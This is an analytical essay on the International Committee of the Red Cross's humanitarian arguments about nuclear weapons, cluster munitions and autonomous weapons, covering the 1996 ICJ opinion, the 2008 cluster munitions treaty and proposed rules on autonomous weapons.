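Coupland remarked in passing that nuclear weapons would meet three of the four criteria, because of burns and radiation sickness, and left the subject to other forums. The ICRC had been uneasy about these weapons since 1945. On 5 September, less than a month after the bombing of Hiroshima, it sent the National Societies a circular, published as *Mankind is faced with a problem of supreme gravity* (1945). The ICRC wrote that air bombardment had already made the distinction between soldiers and civilians almost impossible to apply, and it doubted that international law could keep up with such weapons. But it did not ask for a ban. It thought it useless even to express an opinion on whether the powers would give up the bomb, and it wondered whether they might keep it in reserve as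 "a supreme safeguard against war", as they had refrained from using gas against each other in the Second World War. Governments with nuclear weapons later defended them in much the same terms.

The ICRC issued the circular before it had received its delegates' reports. According to the ICRC's *Remembering Hiroshima*, the delegates found makeshift hospitals without equipment or medicines, and doctors and nurses facing wounds that nobody knew how to treat. The ICRC's *75 years after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, a nuclear threat returns* (2020) estimates that the two bombs had killed 340,000 people by 1950. That year the ICRC asked states to agree on a prohibition, but they did not. When states adopted new rules to protect civilians in 1977, several nuclear powers insisted that the rules did not cover nuclear weapons.

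In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstances. Because no treaty banned them outright, the judges relied largely on general rules. In their advisory opinion of 8 July 1996 they called the rules against indiscriminate weapons and superfluous injury "cardinal principles". They also held that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons even though the law is older than the weapons.

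The judges nevertheless could not agree that the rules prohibited every use of nuclear weapons. Britain had argued that a low-yield weapon fired at warships on the high seas, or at troops in a thinly populated area, might kill comparatively few civilians. The Court noted that no government had explained when such a limited use would be feasible, and it found the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with humanitarian law. It concluded that their use would generally be unlawful, but that it could not say whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and it passed on the president's casting vote. Three of the seven who voted against it thought the law already prohibited nuclear weapons in all circumstances.

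The Martens Clause did not provide an independent ground for a ban either. The Court affirmed that the clause was still in force and called it "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology". But the judges used it mainly to confirm that old principles apply to new weapons, which is close to the weaker reading of the clause. They did not hold that the public's horror of nuclear weapons made them illegal. Governments can also resist a general rule directly. A 2005 ICRC study found that customary law forbids methods of warfare that do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. Lawand notes that, according to the same study, France, Britain and the United States had persistently objected to applying this rule to nuclear weapons.

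### The argument from incapacity

After 1996 the ICRC still largely believed that any use of nuclear weapons would break the law, and it could go on arguing this, but it had no prospect of a better ruling. Its then president, Kellenberger, took another route in a speech to diplomats in Geneva on 20 April 2010, *Bringing the era of nuclear weapons to an end* (Kellenberger, 2010). He repeated that the ICRC found it hard to see how any use could be lawful, then appealed to states to ensure, whatever their views on the law, that nobody ever used these weapons again, and to negotiate a binding treaty to prohibit and eliminate them.

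His argument relied on what the Red Cross knew about relief work. The Hiroshima bomb killed or injured about nine in ten of the city's doctors and nurses. Marcel Junod, who headed the ICRC's delegation in Japan, brought about 15 tons of medicine to the city in September 1945, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center (2021), but he arrived a month after the bombing, when Japan had stopped fighting. In a nuclear war, relief workers would have to cross contaminated ground, possibly under further attack, to reach far more casualties. The ICRC had studied whether it and other agencies could help the victims of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It concluded that almost no capacity to do so existed internationally and that nobody had a realistic plan for creating it. On this argument, the only humanitarian course is to prevent the attack, because nobody could help the victims afterwards.

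Physicians use the same reasoning. IPPNW, the association of doctors that first proposed the campaign against nuclear weapons, made this argument at a UN conference in December 2026 (IPPNW, 2026). Its co-president Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist, began with the principle that guides medicine when there is no cure.

The reasoning resembles the fourth SIrUS criterion, the absence of any proven treatment, but applies it to a whole city rather than a single wound. A good hospital can treat one badly burned patient, but no health service can treat tens of thousands at once. The ICRC also spoke with more authority here than it had in 1999, because defence ministries could question its understanding of what soldiers need but hardly its knowledge of relief work.

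The argument is weaker against the limited uses that Britain had described to the Court, because a single small warhead fired at a ship would not overwhelm the world's hospitals. Kellenberger answered that any use carries a risk of escalation. That is a reasonable prediction, but it is about how governments would behave in a war, and relief workers have no special knowledge of that.

### The 2017 treaty and the nuclear states' reply

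The argument spread quickly because governments could accept it without taking a position on the law. In May 2010 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including its five nuclear powers, expressed deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons. The Red Cross Movement adopted Kellenberger's position in 2011, including the point about relief. Norway hosted a conference on the subject in Oslo in March 2013, and its chair concluded that probably no state or international body could deal with the immediate emergency. Mexico and Austria held further conferences in 2014, and 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017.

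The treaty prohibits states from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Its preamble begins with the humanitarian argument that the consequences of these weapons "cannot be adequately addressed", then turns to older grounds. It declares that any use would violate humanitarian law, which the Court had declined to say in 1996, and would be abhorrent to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The Martens Clause thus entered the treaty as a statement of what the signatories believed. The clause had not obliged them to negotiate, and their statement does not bind states that stayed out of the treaty.

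On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France announced that they would never join the treaty. They said it ignored the realities of international security, and that nuclear deterrence had helped to keep the peace in Europe and North Asia for over seventy years. In 2018 they, Russia and China jointly denied that the treaty could contribute to customary law, which would bind them without their consent. The three governments did not dispute the medical evidence in their reply. In January 2022 all five governments affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They maintain that the certainty of catastrophe deters anyone from starting one, so they accept the facts that Kellenberger described but draw the opposite conclusion.

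The disagreement is therefore about whether keeping the weapons makes their use more or less likely. Hospital records cannot settle that, and neither can the absence of nuclear war since 1945, which either deterrence or luck could explain. Supporters of the ban can reply that nobody will be able to repair the damage if deterrence fails even once. That is a strong reason to want the weapons gone, but it does not show how the world could safely go from nine nuclear states to none.

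The states that joined the treaty held their first review conference in New York, ending on 4 December 2026. They agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear tests, but put off setting up an international trust fund to pay for this help, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). None of the countries that carried out the tests had joined the treaty.

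## Testing a weapon's reliability: cluster munitions

Unlike nuclear deterrence, cluster munitions could be judged on field evidence. Armies had used them in at least 24 countries and territories by 2007, according to the ICRC's *Report of the Expert Meeting* (2007), and bomb disposal teams could count the submunitions that had failed to explode. The case against these weapons relied more on those counts than on surgeons' records.

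### How cluster munitions harm civilians

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters small explosives called submunitions or bomblets. The American CBU-87 bomb holds 202 of them. Each can pierce armour, and its casing breaks into fragments that kill people nearby. NATO armies stocked such weapons during the Cold War to stop massed Warsaw Pact tanks.

The attack itself covers a wide area. One launcher firing its twelve M26 rockets scatters 7,728 bomblets over 200,000 square metres. In recent wars commanders had often used cluster munitions against a single gun or anti-aircraft position, which put people living nearby inside the area under attack. On 31 March 2003 a cluster strike on a neighbourhood of al-Hilla, in Iraq, killed 38 civilians and injured 156.

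Some bomblets fail to explode and lie on the ground, in trees or under the soil until somebody disturbs them. In 1943 German aircraft dropped about a thousand on the English port of Grimsby, and almost as many people died afterwards while moving or collecting them as died in the raid. American aircraft dropped some 270 million on Laos between 1964 and 1973. The ICRC's *Cluster Munition Contamination* (2008) estimates that 9 to 27 million remained unexploded, although the 10 to 30 percent failure rate it cites would leave 27 to 81 million.

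The rule against superfluous injury was little help to critics of cluster munitions. According to a legal commentary published by the United Nations, the weapon's effects on soldiers are horrific but differ little from those of other fragmentation weapons. Critics therefore relied on the rule against indiscriminate weapons, which meant they had to show where bomblets landed and how many failed to explode.

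### Kosovo

The ICRC had unusually good access to Kosovo after NATO's eleven-week air war in 1999. Its consultant Maslen (2000) reported in *Explosive Remnants of War* that NATO had dropped 1,392 cluster bombs there, containing 289,536 bomblets. NATO estimated that 10 percent had failed, which would have left roughly 30,000 unexploded. A disposal specialist in the peacekeeping force had found failure rates between 3 and 26 percent per canister, averaging 10 to 15 percent. The bomblets' fuses worked best against hard surfaces, but rain had softened the ground and Yugoslav troops had sheltered among trees. Clearance teams also found bomblets as far as two or three kilometres from the targets NATO had listed.

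According to United Nations records, anti-personnel mines killed or injured 176 people in the year after the war, and bomblets killed or injured 151. Bomblets killed 50 of their victims, about one in three, while mines killed 22, or one in eight. Bomblet victims were also 4.9 times as likely as mine victims to be under 14. Because the numbers were small, the true ratio could lie anywhere from 2.3 to 10.3, but even 2.3 is a large difference. Many children thought the brightly coloured bomblets were duds and played with them.

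Maslen's report recommended that states prohibit the use of cluster bombs against military targets in populated areas and make users responsible for clearing unexploded bomblets. It also called for manufacturers to fit bomblets with devices that destroy them if they fail to explode on impact, and for armies to suspend use until states had agreed on rules. Human Rights Watch had already condemned the weapons in *Ticking Time Bombs*, published while NATO was still bombing, arguing that unexploded bomblets in effect became anti-personnel mines.

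### Claimed and actual failure rates

Israel's war with Hezbollah in the summer of 2006 provided a much larger test. Israel fired about four million bomblets into southern Lebanon, according to Israeli press reports. Using an assumed failure rate, the UN clearance centre estimated that up to a million had failed to explode. By 13 April 2007 clearance teams had found and destroyed 144,049. Unexploded munitions, almost all of them bomblets, had killed or injured 217 civilians by December 2007.

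Some of the failures were easy to explain because Israel had used American bombs loaded in the early 1970s. One still carried a plate stating that its warranty ended in June 1973. The Israeli M85 bomblet mattered more to the argument because it was a modern design with a self-destruct device, the improvement that Maslen's report had recommended.

| Bomblet | Rate claimed or measured in tests | Rate found after use |
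|---|---|---|
| British BL755 | 5–7%, according to the British government | At least 9.6%, Falkland Islands, 1982 |
| Types used in Kosovo | 2–4%, as experts told clearance staff | 3–26% per canister, 1999 |
| M85 with self-destruct device | 0.06% "hazardous" duds, according to the maker; 1.1–2.3% of all bomblets in Norwegian and British tests | 5–10%, Lebanon, 2006 |

Some of the gap for the M85 comes from counting different things. Israel Military Industries, the maker, gave a rate for "hazardous" duds only, apparently meaning armed ones. In September 2006 the Norwegian army fired 192 shells, each holding 49 bomblets almost identical to the M85. Nine of the duds were armed, or about 0.1 percent of the bomblets fired, which is close to the maker's figure. In Lebanon, 30 to 50 percent of the M85 duds seemed to be armed. If 6 percent of the bomblets failed there, armed duds made up 2 to 3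 percent of those fired, about twenty to thirty times the Norwegian rate.

The ground explains part of the remaining difference. Norway fired onto a flat field of sand and gravel. Ove Dullum, who presented the results, said that vegetation contributes most to bomblet failures, and that regular tests on overgrown ground would leave Norway with its own unexploded ordnance problem. An earlier test of an American bomblet on rough, overgrown ground had produced a failure rate above 60 percent. Armies test on ground they can clear afterwards, which is also where fuses work best.

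The Norwegian test showed little about the self-destruct device because the main fuse seldom failed. The device was needed in only 35 cases, and it worked in 26.

The field figures had weaknesses too. Chris Clark, who managed the UN clearance work, did not know how many M85s Israel had fired. At one site his teams worked out the number from empty shells, packaging and the holes left by exploding bomblets, and they commonly found three duds per 49-bomblet shell. Several government experts doubted that such a count could yield a reliable rate. Clark replied that it did not matter whether the rate was 6 or 10 percent, since it was clearly above 1 percent, the standard several governments then proposed. Dullum looked at similar evidence and also thought a rate above 5 percent was quite probable.

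### The call of November 2006

On 7 November 2006, less than three months after the ceasefire in Lebanon, the ICRC's director for international law addressed the CCW review conference in Geneva. Spoerri (2006), in *ICRC statement to the Third Review Conference*, asked every state to:

- end the use of "inaccurate and unreliable" cluster munitions immediately;
- prohibit attacks with cluster munitions on any military objective in a populated area;
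- eliminate its stocks of the inaccurate and unreliable types, and transfer none of them in the meantime.

He also called for a new international instrument and offered to host a meeting of experts to work out its elements. He said the ICRC "does not take lightly" a decision to call for regulation of a specific weapon, but that the severe and disproportionate harm to people made it necessary.

That was six years after the Kosovo report, and more than thirty years after thirteen states proposed a ban on anti-personnel cluster warheads in 1974. After Kosovo, the ICRC sought rules on unexploded munitions of every kind, and states adopted a protocol on them in 2003. Governments could accept a duty to clean up more easily than limits on the weapons they fired, and the protocol does not specifically restrict any weapon or require armies to reduce failure rates. Swissinfo's *ICRC demands urgent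 action on cluster bombs* reported that only about twenty governments had ratified it by November 2006, and that Israel and the United States were not among them.

Resistance from governments also slowed the work. John Borrie, a disarmament researcher, wrote in Disarmament Insight's *The ICRC and cluster munitions* (2007) that the ICRC had done much of the early work "in the face of widespread state apathy". The belief that better fuses would solve the problem probably slowed it too. The ICRC's own report had recommended self-destruct devices, but no army used bomblets fitted with them on a large scale until the 2006 war in Lebanon, which gave the ICRC evidence against its earlier remedy.

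The ICRC still did not ask for a ban on the whole class. Its *Cluster Munitions* (2008) explained that governments had no agreed definition of the term, which could cover any weapon that releases several explosive submunitions. The ICRC believed that two features had caused the harm. It called submunitions "inaccurate" if nobody could aim them precisely after release, and "unreliable" if their type failed in large numbers.

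The ICRC had rejected a similar compromise on mines. But a mine is designed to lie in place until a victim sets it off, whereas a bomblet does so only when it fails. A cluster munition that did not endanger civilians after the fighting was therefore at least conceivable. The ICRC kept its wording as campaigners moved ahead in 2007. Kellenberger (2008), in *Cluster munitions*, told the final negotiating conference that some might find the aim too modest, but that it would stigmatise the vast majority of existing types.

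### Can engineers solve the problem?

The expert meeting that Spoerri had offered took place in Montreux from 18 to 20 April 2007. According to Disarmament Insight, about 90 people from governments, international organisations and campaign groups attended.

Lieutenant Colonel Stephen Olejasz made the military case, presenting cluster munitions as a quick way to strike scattered or moving targets with a small force. Others asked for examples of battles in which no other weapon would have worked. One military participant replied that such examples existed but that he was not prepared to present them. The best example came from Colin King, a munitions specialist critical of the weapon. He said that observers largely credited the brevity of the 1991 ground war to cluster strikes on Iraqi troops in the open desert.

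Defenders also argued that without cluster munitions armies would have to drop far more ordinary bombs. A participant answered that if 5 percent of 500 ordinary bombs fail, they leave 25 duds, but at the same failure rate 500 cluster bombs with 202 bomblets each leave 5,050.

Much of the meeting dealt with technical remedies. King explained that a factory can test every electronic fuse but only samples of mechanical ones. Lee Springer, a fuse designer, reported that newer American fuses worked more than 99 percent of the time but cost more. Another participant cited a 1993 estimate that refitting the existing American stock would cost $11 to $13 billion. Several participants objected to calling any dud safe. In one national test, engineers put unarmed duds in a cement mixer to imitate what happens during rebuilding, and some exploded.

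Sun Tao, the Chinese speaker, opposed any compulsory reliability standard. He said that poorer countries could not afford it and that good results in the factory do not guarantee low failure rates in war. He concluded that armies should apply the existing law more carefully. His point about factory results also helped the case for a ban, because it implied that testing could not show that a bomblet was safe.

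Opponents of new rules asked why armies that ignored the existing ones would obey others. Annette Bjørseth, who argued for a new treaty, replied that states could remove the weapons altogether by destroying stocks and forbidding transfers. Her side also had an effective response to officers who described lawyers and commanders carefully weighing each strike. If they had done so in every war from Laos to Lebanon, treaty supporters argued, either the law permitted the harm to civilians or the weapon made it unavoidable.

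### What the treaty bans

States that wanted a strong treaty negotiated it outside the CCW, in the Oslo process, and adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008. Article 2(2) starts with a broad definition of a cluster munition as any conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It then lists exceptions, including munitions designed for smoke, flares or electronic effects.

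Article 2(2)(c), the most important exception, excludes munitions that have all five features it requires to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the dangers of unexploded submunitions. The German SMArt 155 artillery shell meets these conditions, but the shell that carries the M85 does not.

| Required feature | SMArt 155 | Shell with M85 bomblets |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | Two | 49 |
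| Each weighs more than 4 kg | Yes | No, about 0.3 kg |
| Each can detect and engage a single target | Yes, with radar, infrared and radiometric sensors | No, it explodes on impact |
| Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism | Yes | No, it has a pyrotechnic one |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Yes, its battery runs down | No |
| Result | Permitted | Banned |

When the SMArt shell opens, each submunition scans the ground as it falls. It fires if its sensors detect a vehicle and otherwise destroys itself. The treaty also sets a maximum number and a minimum weight for submunitions. The American CBU-105 bomb releases forty warheads that detect vehicles in much the same way, but it does not meet these limits because it has too many warheads and each weighs less than 4 kilograms.

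The definition contains no failure rate. Germany had proposed a limit of 1 percent in tests, a maximum number of submunitions and a requirement for sensors, and the treaty kept versions of the last two. At Montreux, the Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups, objected that a failure limit would leave governments judging their own weapons. Even a true rate of 1 percent would leave about 77 duds from one full launch of M26 rockets. Evidence about reliability contributed most to the case for a ban, but it also made reliability tests too doubtful to write into law.

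### Who has to prove what

Armies could usually keep a weapon until humanitarian organisations proved it unacceptable. Brian Rappert, a sociologist, and Richard Moyes, then at Landmine Action, argued that the 2008 treaty's definition of cluster munitions turned this around. Because it covers nearly every munition with explosive submunitions, governments that wanted to keep a particular design had to argue for an exception. Dunworth (2020), in *Humanitarian Disarmament Consolidated*, likewise concludes that the definition "essentially reversed the burden of proof".

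The burden of proof began shifting to governments before the final negotiations. At Montreux, Mark Hiznay of Human Rights Watch argued that so many types of cluster munition had caused harm that governments must now show that any given type is acceptable. Lieutenant Colonel Jim Burke, who had cleared bomblets in Lebanon between 1985 and 2000, reached the same view in his summary of the military debate. By February 2008 the ICRC held that governments seeking an exemption "will need to prove" that their weapons would not cause the same harm.

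Eric Steinmyller, who spoke at Montreux on France's approach, asked whether states could rule out technical progress in advance. Article 2(2)(c) partly meets this objection by allowing some new designs, but a future shell with twelve submunitions would still be illegal, even if its makers proved them accurate and reliable. Governments can argue for exceptions while they negotiate a treaty, but they have much less opportunity afterwards if the treaty sets a fixed list of features.

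It is also doubtful whether the weapons that passed had met the burden. Armies had used sensor-fused munitions in combat only once, in Iraq in 2003, and Hiznay described their effects there as unclear. Negotiators accepted them largely because of their design, but the M85's design had also looked good. The best answer to this objection is the limit on the number of submunitions. A SMArt shell carries two, so it can leave at most two duds, while clearance teams in Lebanon commonly found three from a single M85 shell that had mostly worked.

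## Judging the loss of human control: autonomous weapons

The cluster munitions treaty permits the SMArt 155 shell, whose submunitions use their own sensors to find vehicles. The gunner chooses only the area, so no person decides which vehicle is hit. That makes the shell an autonomous weapon under the definition the ICRC uses. Once a person activates such a weapon, it strikes whatever matches a stored description, which the ICRC calls a target profile. A profile can be a shape, speed, heat signature or weight. The user does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where.

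The definition depends on how a weapon works, regardless of how advanced it is. A landmine meets the definition without any computer, while a drone that flies itself but waits for a person to pick the target does not. The ICRC was therefore judging a process that armies already used in some weapons and that most states had banned in anti-personnel mines. The newer weapons it feared had no record of victims, so its surgeons could not supply evidence of harm.

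### Seven years of leaving the form open

In March 2014, the ICRC brought together 21 states and 13 independent experts in Geneva, more than two years after its president first publicly raised the subject of autonomous weapons. States had no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, so the ICRC supplied a working one for the meeting (ICRC, 2014). It held a second meeting on 15 and 16 March 2016, which focused on the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets.

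From 2015 the ICRC urged states to agree on limits, but it did not specify whether these should be law, policy or shared practice. In March 2019 it was still asking CCW members whether they needed new "policies, standards or rules". It had moved faster on mines, calling for a ban ten months after the Montreux symposium.

The ICRC drew the content of its eventual position from two studies. The first was a 2018 report on ethics. According to the Italian research centre L'Osservatorio, the ICRC discussed whether the Martens Clause could allow a machine to make decisions about life and death. The ICRC concluded that ethical concerns might rule out weapons that target people, and might even limit those that target objects. In June 2020 it published the second study, on what human control requires in practice, with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). By July it could list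 the kinds of limits it wanted, which covered predictability, types of target, duration and area of use, surroundings, and supervision.

On 12 May 2021 the ICRC's president, Peter Maurer, asked states for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. In the accompanying paper, the ICRC (2021) acknowledged that it had previously left the legal form open. It explained that its studies now allowed more detailed recommendations, and that without binding rules armies might adopt practices that eroded existing law. It cited no new injuries. The CCW review conference due that December probably also influenced the timing. In March 2022 the ICRC told CCW members that, after eight years of talks, it doubted voluntary commitments alone would be effective or timely. It seems to have called for binding rules once it knew what they should contain and had lost confidence in weaker measures.

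In Defense One's *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons*, the German researcher Frank Sauer called the ICRC's announcement "potentially game-changing" because the organisation's stance had greatly affected earlier bans. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expected many states to be guided by it. He saw it as combining ideas from campaigners, some of whom wanted a total ban, and from the US government, which wanted armies to comply with existing law. He also predicted that if states took up the proposals, they would argue about what words such as "unpredictable" meant.

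### Two prohibitions and a set of limits

The ICRC asked states to divide autonomous weapons into those they would ban and those they would restrict. It wants them to:

- prohibit weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
- prohibit weapons that armies design or use to attack people directly;
- restrict all others, by limiting their targets, the time and area in which they operate and the number of strikes, by keeping them away from civilians, and by requiring that a person can supervise them and switch them off.

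The limit on targets would confine these weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. A hotel or a civilian truck can also become a lawful target, but only while soldiers are using it.

Campaigners had asked for more than the ICRC. Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that only an absolute ban on fully autonomous weapons could address all its concerns. The campaign group Article 36 came closer to the ICRC's eventual position in *Targeting people* (2019), which called for a ban on systems that target people but warned that this would not be enough by itself. The ICRC cited that briefing in 2021, though its own ethics report had already raised the possibility of such a ban. After Maurer's speech, Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* welcomed both the call for new law and the structure of the proposed rules.

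The table applies the proposal to an anti-personnel mine, a gun that defends a ship against missiles, and a loitering munition, which is a small armed aircraft that circles until it finds something to attack.

| Question | Anti-personnel mine | Ship's close-in gun | Loitering munition using machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a strike? | Pressure or a tripwire | An object that moves like an incoming missile | An image that software classifies as a target |
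| Can the user predict the effects? | How it works, but not who will step on it or when | Yes, on the open sea | Doubtful, and no if it keeps learning after launch |
| Does it target people? | Yes | No | Depends on its target profile |
| Can a person stop it? | No | Yes, an operator watches it | Only while the radio link works |
| Result | Prohibited | Permitted within limits | Prohibited if it targets people or is unpredictable, otherwise restricted |

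A ship's gun such as the American Phalanx, which detects incoming missiles and fires at them automatically, meets the proposed limits because of where and how sailors use it. The same gun would break the limit on surroundings if a crew left it in automatic mode near a busy airport.

The loitering munition is harder to classify. If an operator watches the video and chooses the target, it is not an autonomous weapon. If it attacks on its own whenever its software recognises a soldier, the second prohibition covers it. A version that looks for utility trucks would break the limit on targets, because fleeing civilians drive similar trucks. The unclear case is a version that looks only for tanks. The ICRC expects weapons with machine learning to be unpredictable in many cases, and it regards a system that goes on learning after launch as especially dangerous, because it may strike in unforeseen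 circumstances. But an engineer can freeze the software before launch and test it on thousands of images. The ICRC's test requires "sufficient" understanding but gives no error rate, so governments could disagree about whether this version passes.

Anti-vehicle mines are hard to classify under the proposed rules. They target objects, so the ban on attacking people would not cover them, and the 1997 mine treaty leaves them lawful. But a simple pressure fuse cannot distinguish a tank from a bus, nobody supervises the mines, and they may stay active for years. On a plain reading, they would break most of the proposed limits unless an army fenced them off and fitted them with self-destruct devices. Negotiators would have to decide whether to exempt them. In November 2025, the ICRC (2025) supported focused talks on anti-vehicle mines, in a passage separate from its comments on autonomous weapons.

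### Why the law needs a human judgement

The ICRC set out its legal case most fully in October 2025, and reissued it that December with a summary, as *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. The argument begins with rules addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC holds that only human beings can do this in the legal sense, so whoever activates the weapon must judge whether the attack is lawful and remains accountable for that judgment.

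This makes it important to know when an attack begins. If it began only when the sensors responded, nobody would be judging anything. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. The amended CCW protocol on mines similarly applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine. So commanders must judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. They can do this for a gun that defends a ship for ten minutes, but hardly for a munition that searches a city for a day.

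The principle of distinction requires armies to attack only fighters and military objects. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them remains protected, but one who steals them for the enemy is a lawful target during the theft. A sensor would register the same movements in both cases. The law also protects soldiers who surrender, but they do so in many ways, and states disagree on whether a white flag means surrender or a wish to negotiate. A soldier who is wounded can change from a lawful target to a protected person within seconds.

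Proportionality forbids an attack if the commander should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The harm and the advantage both depend on where and when the strike happens. Destroying a military truck outside a school is likely to harm more civilians than destroying it on an empty road, and the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which will happen. If several strikes serve one purpose, such as disabling an air-defence system radar by radar, the ICRC accepts that a commander may take that purpose into account, but otherwise each strike must be justified separately.

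The duty of precaution requires armies to do what is feasible to check their targets and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The ICRC argues that commanders cannot use a weapon's speed to excuse a failure to do so. If they could feasibly have used another weapon that let a person intervene and reduce the harm to civilians, the law may have required them to use it.

The argument strongly supports limits on time, area and targets. Its support for banning weapons that target people is weaker, because a human does make a decision when activating the weapon. To justify that ban, the ICRC must also claim that nobody could know enough about the people the weapon might strike. It presents this claim as a judgement, finding it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" without a significant risk of violations. Critics could reply that an artillery crew firing at a distant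 trench also cannot spare a soldier who is surrendering there. The crew does choose the place and moment using current information, but a weapon that stays active for two minutes over one trench differs little in that respect.

The ICRC's argument is stronger when weapons are used in large numbers. The law of war forbids armies to fight on the basis that there will be no survivors. If a commander released a swarm that could not recognise surrender or severe wounds, it could keep striking soldiers who were out of the fight until none survived.

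### The argument from dignity

The legal argument against autonomous weapons depends on what machines can do, so better machines could weaken it. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, separated the question of whether autonomous weapons can comply with the law ("can they do it?") from whether machines should have power over human life at all ("should they do it?") (Heyns, 2017). Someone could accept that a machine distinguished soldiers from civilians perfectly and still answer no to the second question.

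The ICRC's October 2025 paper deals almost entirely with the first question and explicitly leaves ethics and the Martens Clause aside. The ICRC had made the ethical case in 2021, arguing that only human beings have moral agency, so a killing without human deliberation lacks a morally responsible decision and fails to recognise the dignity of the person killed. It called this "death by algorithm". It added that a person may hold fire even when the law permits killing, whereas a machine strikes whenever something matches its target profile.

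A defender of autonomous weapons can say that soldiers have long died under bombs dropped by people who never saw them, and that it is unclear what dignity a distant human choice gave them. The point about restraint is easier to test against experience, but it can support either side, since a machine cannot show mercy but also does not shoot out of panic or revenge. The ethical argument therefore persuades mainly those who think a human must be responsible for the decision to kill, whatever the results. Many governments and scientists do think so, and the ICRC can appeal to their view under the Martens Clause, although that clause has never produced a ban by itself.

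The ethical argument also applies to weapons that the proposed ban would allow. The ICRC's proposal would let an autonomous weapon attack a tank, even though a tank has a crew. The ICRC accepts that its ethical concerns apply to every autonomous weapon that endangers people and are most acute where people are the target. Its 2020 study with SIPRI raised the same problem about crewed aircraft, vehicles and buildings. This limit on the ban has a practical advantage, since armies already use sensor-fused munitions against tanks, while in 2021 the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapon in use against people except mines.

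### Evidence without a record of victims

Some governments have told the ICRC that they see too little evidence of harm to justify new rules. In its March 2022 statement, the ICRC answered that the evidence already existed, because weapons set off by their victims had injured civilians for decades. Most states had acted on that evidence by banning anti-personnel mines.

Autonomous weapons resemble mines in that a sensor responds to whoever is there, and the user cannot know who that will be. But much of the harm that ICRC surgeons recorded came from mines that stayed active after a war ended, and a flying weapon with an hour's fuel does not stay active for decades. The history of mines therefore supports limits on duration and area more directly than it supports a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people.

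The ICRC also drew on civilian engineering in a technical paper for the CCW (ICRC, 2019), which noted that industry standards for factory robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for supervision, a way to switch the system off, predictability and the conditions of operation. Manufacturers had imposed these rules in settings where nobody was trying to make the machines fail. In war, an enemy will jam them, hack them or disguise vehicles to mislead their sensors, which makes them less reliable than in peacetime. This comparison is good evidence of unpredictability, but the same standards show that engineers accept autonomous machines near people under certain conditions. They do not establish what those conditions should be in war.

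The ICRC looked at how armies used the autonomous weapons they already had. In 2021 it found that armies mostly aimed these weapons at missiles, radars, ships and vehicles, ran them for short periods, kept civilians away and had an operator watching. It based its proposed restrictions on these practices, so it could tell defence ministries that the restrictions would rule out little of what they were already doing.

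According to the ICRC, a software upgrade or a change of doctrine would be enough to make many remote-controlled weapons autonomous. Some armies guarded borders with "sentry guns" that could select human targets but needed a person's permission to fire, and manufacturers had already offered versions that could fire without it. General John Murray, who headed US Army Futures Command, said in January 2021 that he was not sure any human could keep up with a drone swarm. He was talking about "non-lethal decisions" in defence against drones, but the pressure for speed also applies to attacks.

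### Attacks on people, as known in 2026

On 25 August 2026 Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, told reporters that armies were using autonomous weapons on the battlefield and in "broader environments" than before, and that this raised the risk to civilians. *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (Larson, 2026), which reported his remarks, added that experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, a Reuters report in The Standard, said the same and gave anti-missile systems on warships as an example of autonomous weapons in use.

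An Associated Press report carried by PBS said the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any battlefield use, which seems to contradict Gisel. The report and Gisel were probably using the term "autonomous weapons" differently. Many navies have such weapons if the term includes ships' automatic guns, but there is no confirmed case of a drone that hunts people.

The likeliest candidate for an autonomous weapon attack came from Ukraine. *UN, Red Cross heads warn autonomous weapons poised to cross* (Louis, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that a Russian drone controlled by an experimental AI system instead of a human pilot had killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July. Louis's account does not establish whether the software chose the people or a Russian operator had selected a vehicle or building before launch. The ICRC wants to ban weapons that do the first, but the second might not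 count as an autonomous weapon under its definition. The UN's own account of that week, UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls*, referred only to "unconfirmed reports" of fully autonomous drones in battle.

Outside investigators will often be unable to tell whether a person or a program chose a target. A surgeon can recognise a mine injury, but a drone wound looks the same either way. The evidence is in the software and the operator's records, which armies hold. The ICRC's case therefore depends less on proving that an autonomous attack has already happened than its warnings about a "moral red line" might suggest.

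### The case against new rules

Governments that oppose a treaty argue that existing law, applied through national reviews of new weapons, is enough. The ICRC concedes much of this. It believes the law already forbids weapons whose effects nobody can predict, because they are indiscriminate, and that a rigorous review should already lead to many of the limits it proposes. It still wants a treaty because governments disagree about what the existing rules require, which it says a treaty would settle. National reviews also have practical limits, since a reviewer would have to examine a weapon again whenever machine learning changed how it selected or attacked targets. The ICRC's case is convincing for unpredictable weapons. Its proposed ban on weapons that target people, however, goes beyond what many governments think the law contains, and is easier to defend openly as a new rule.

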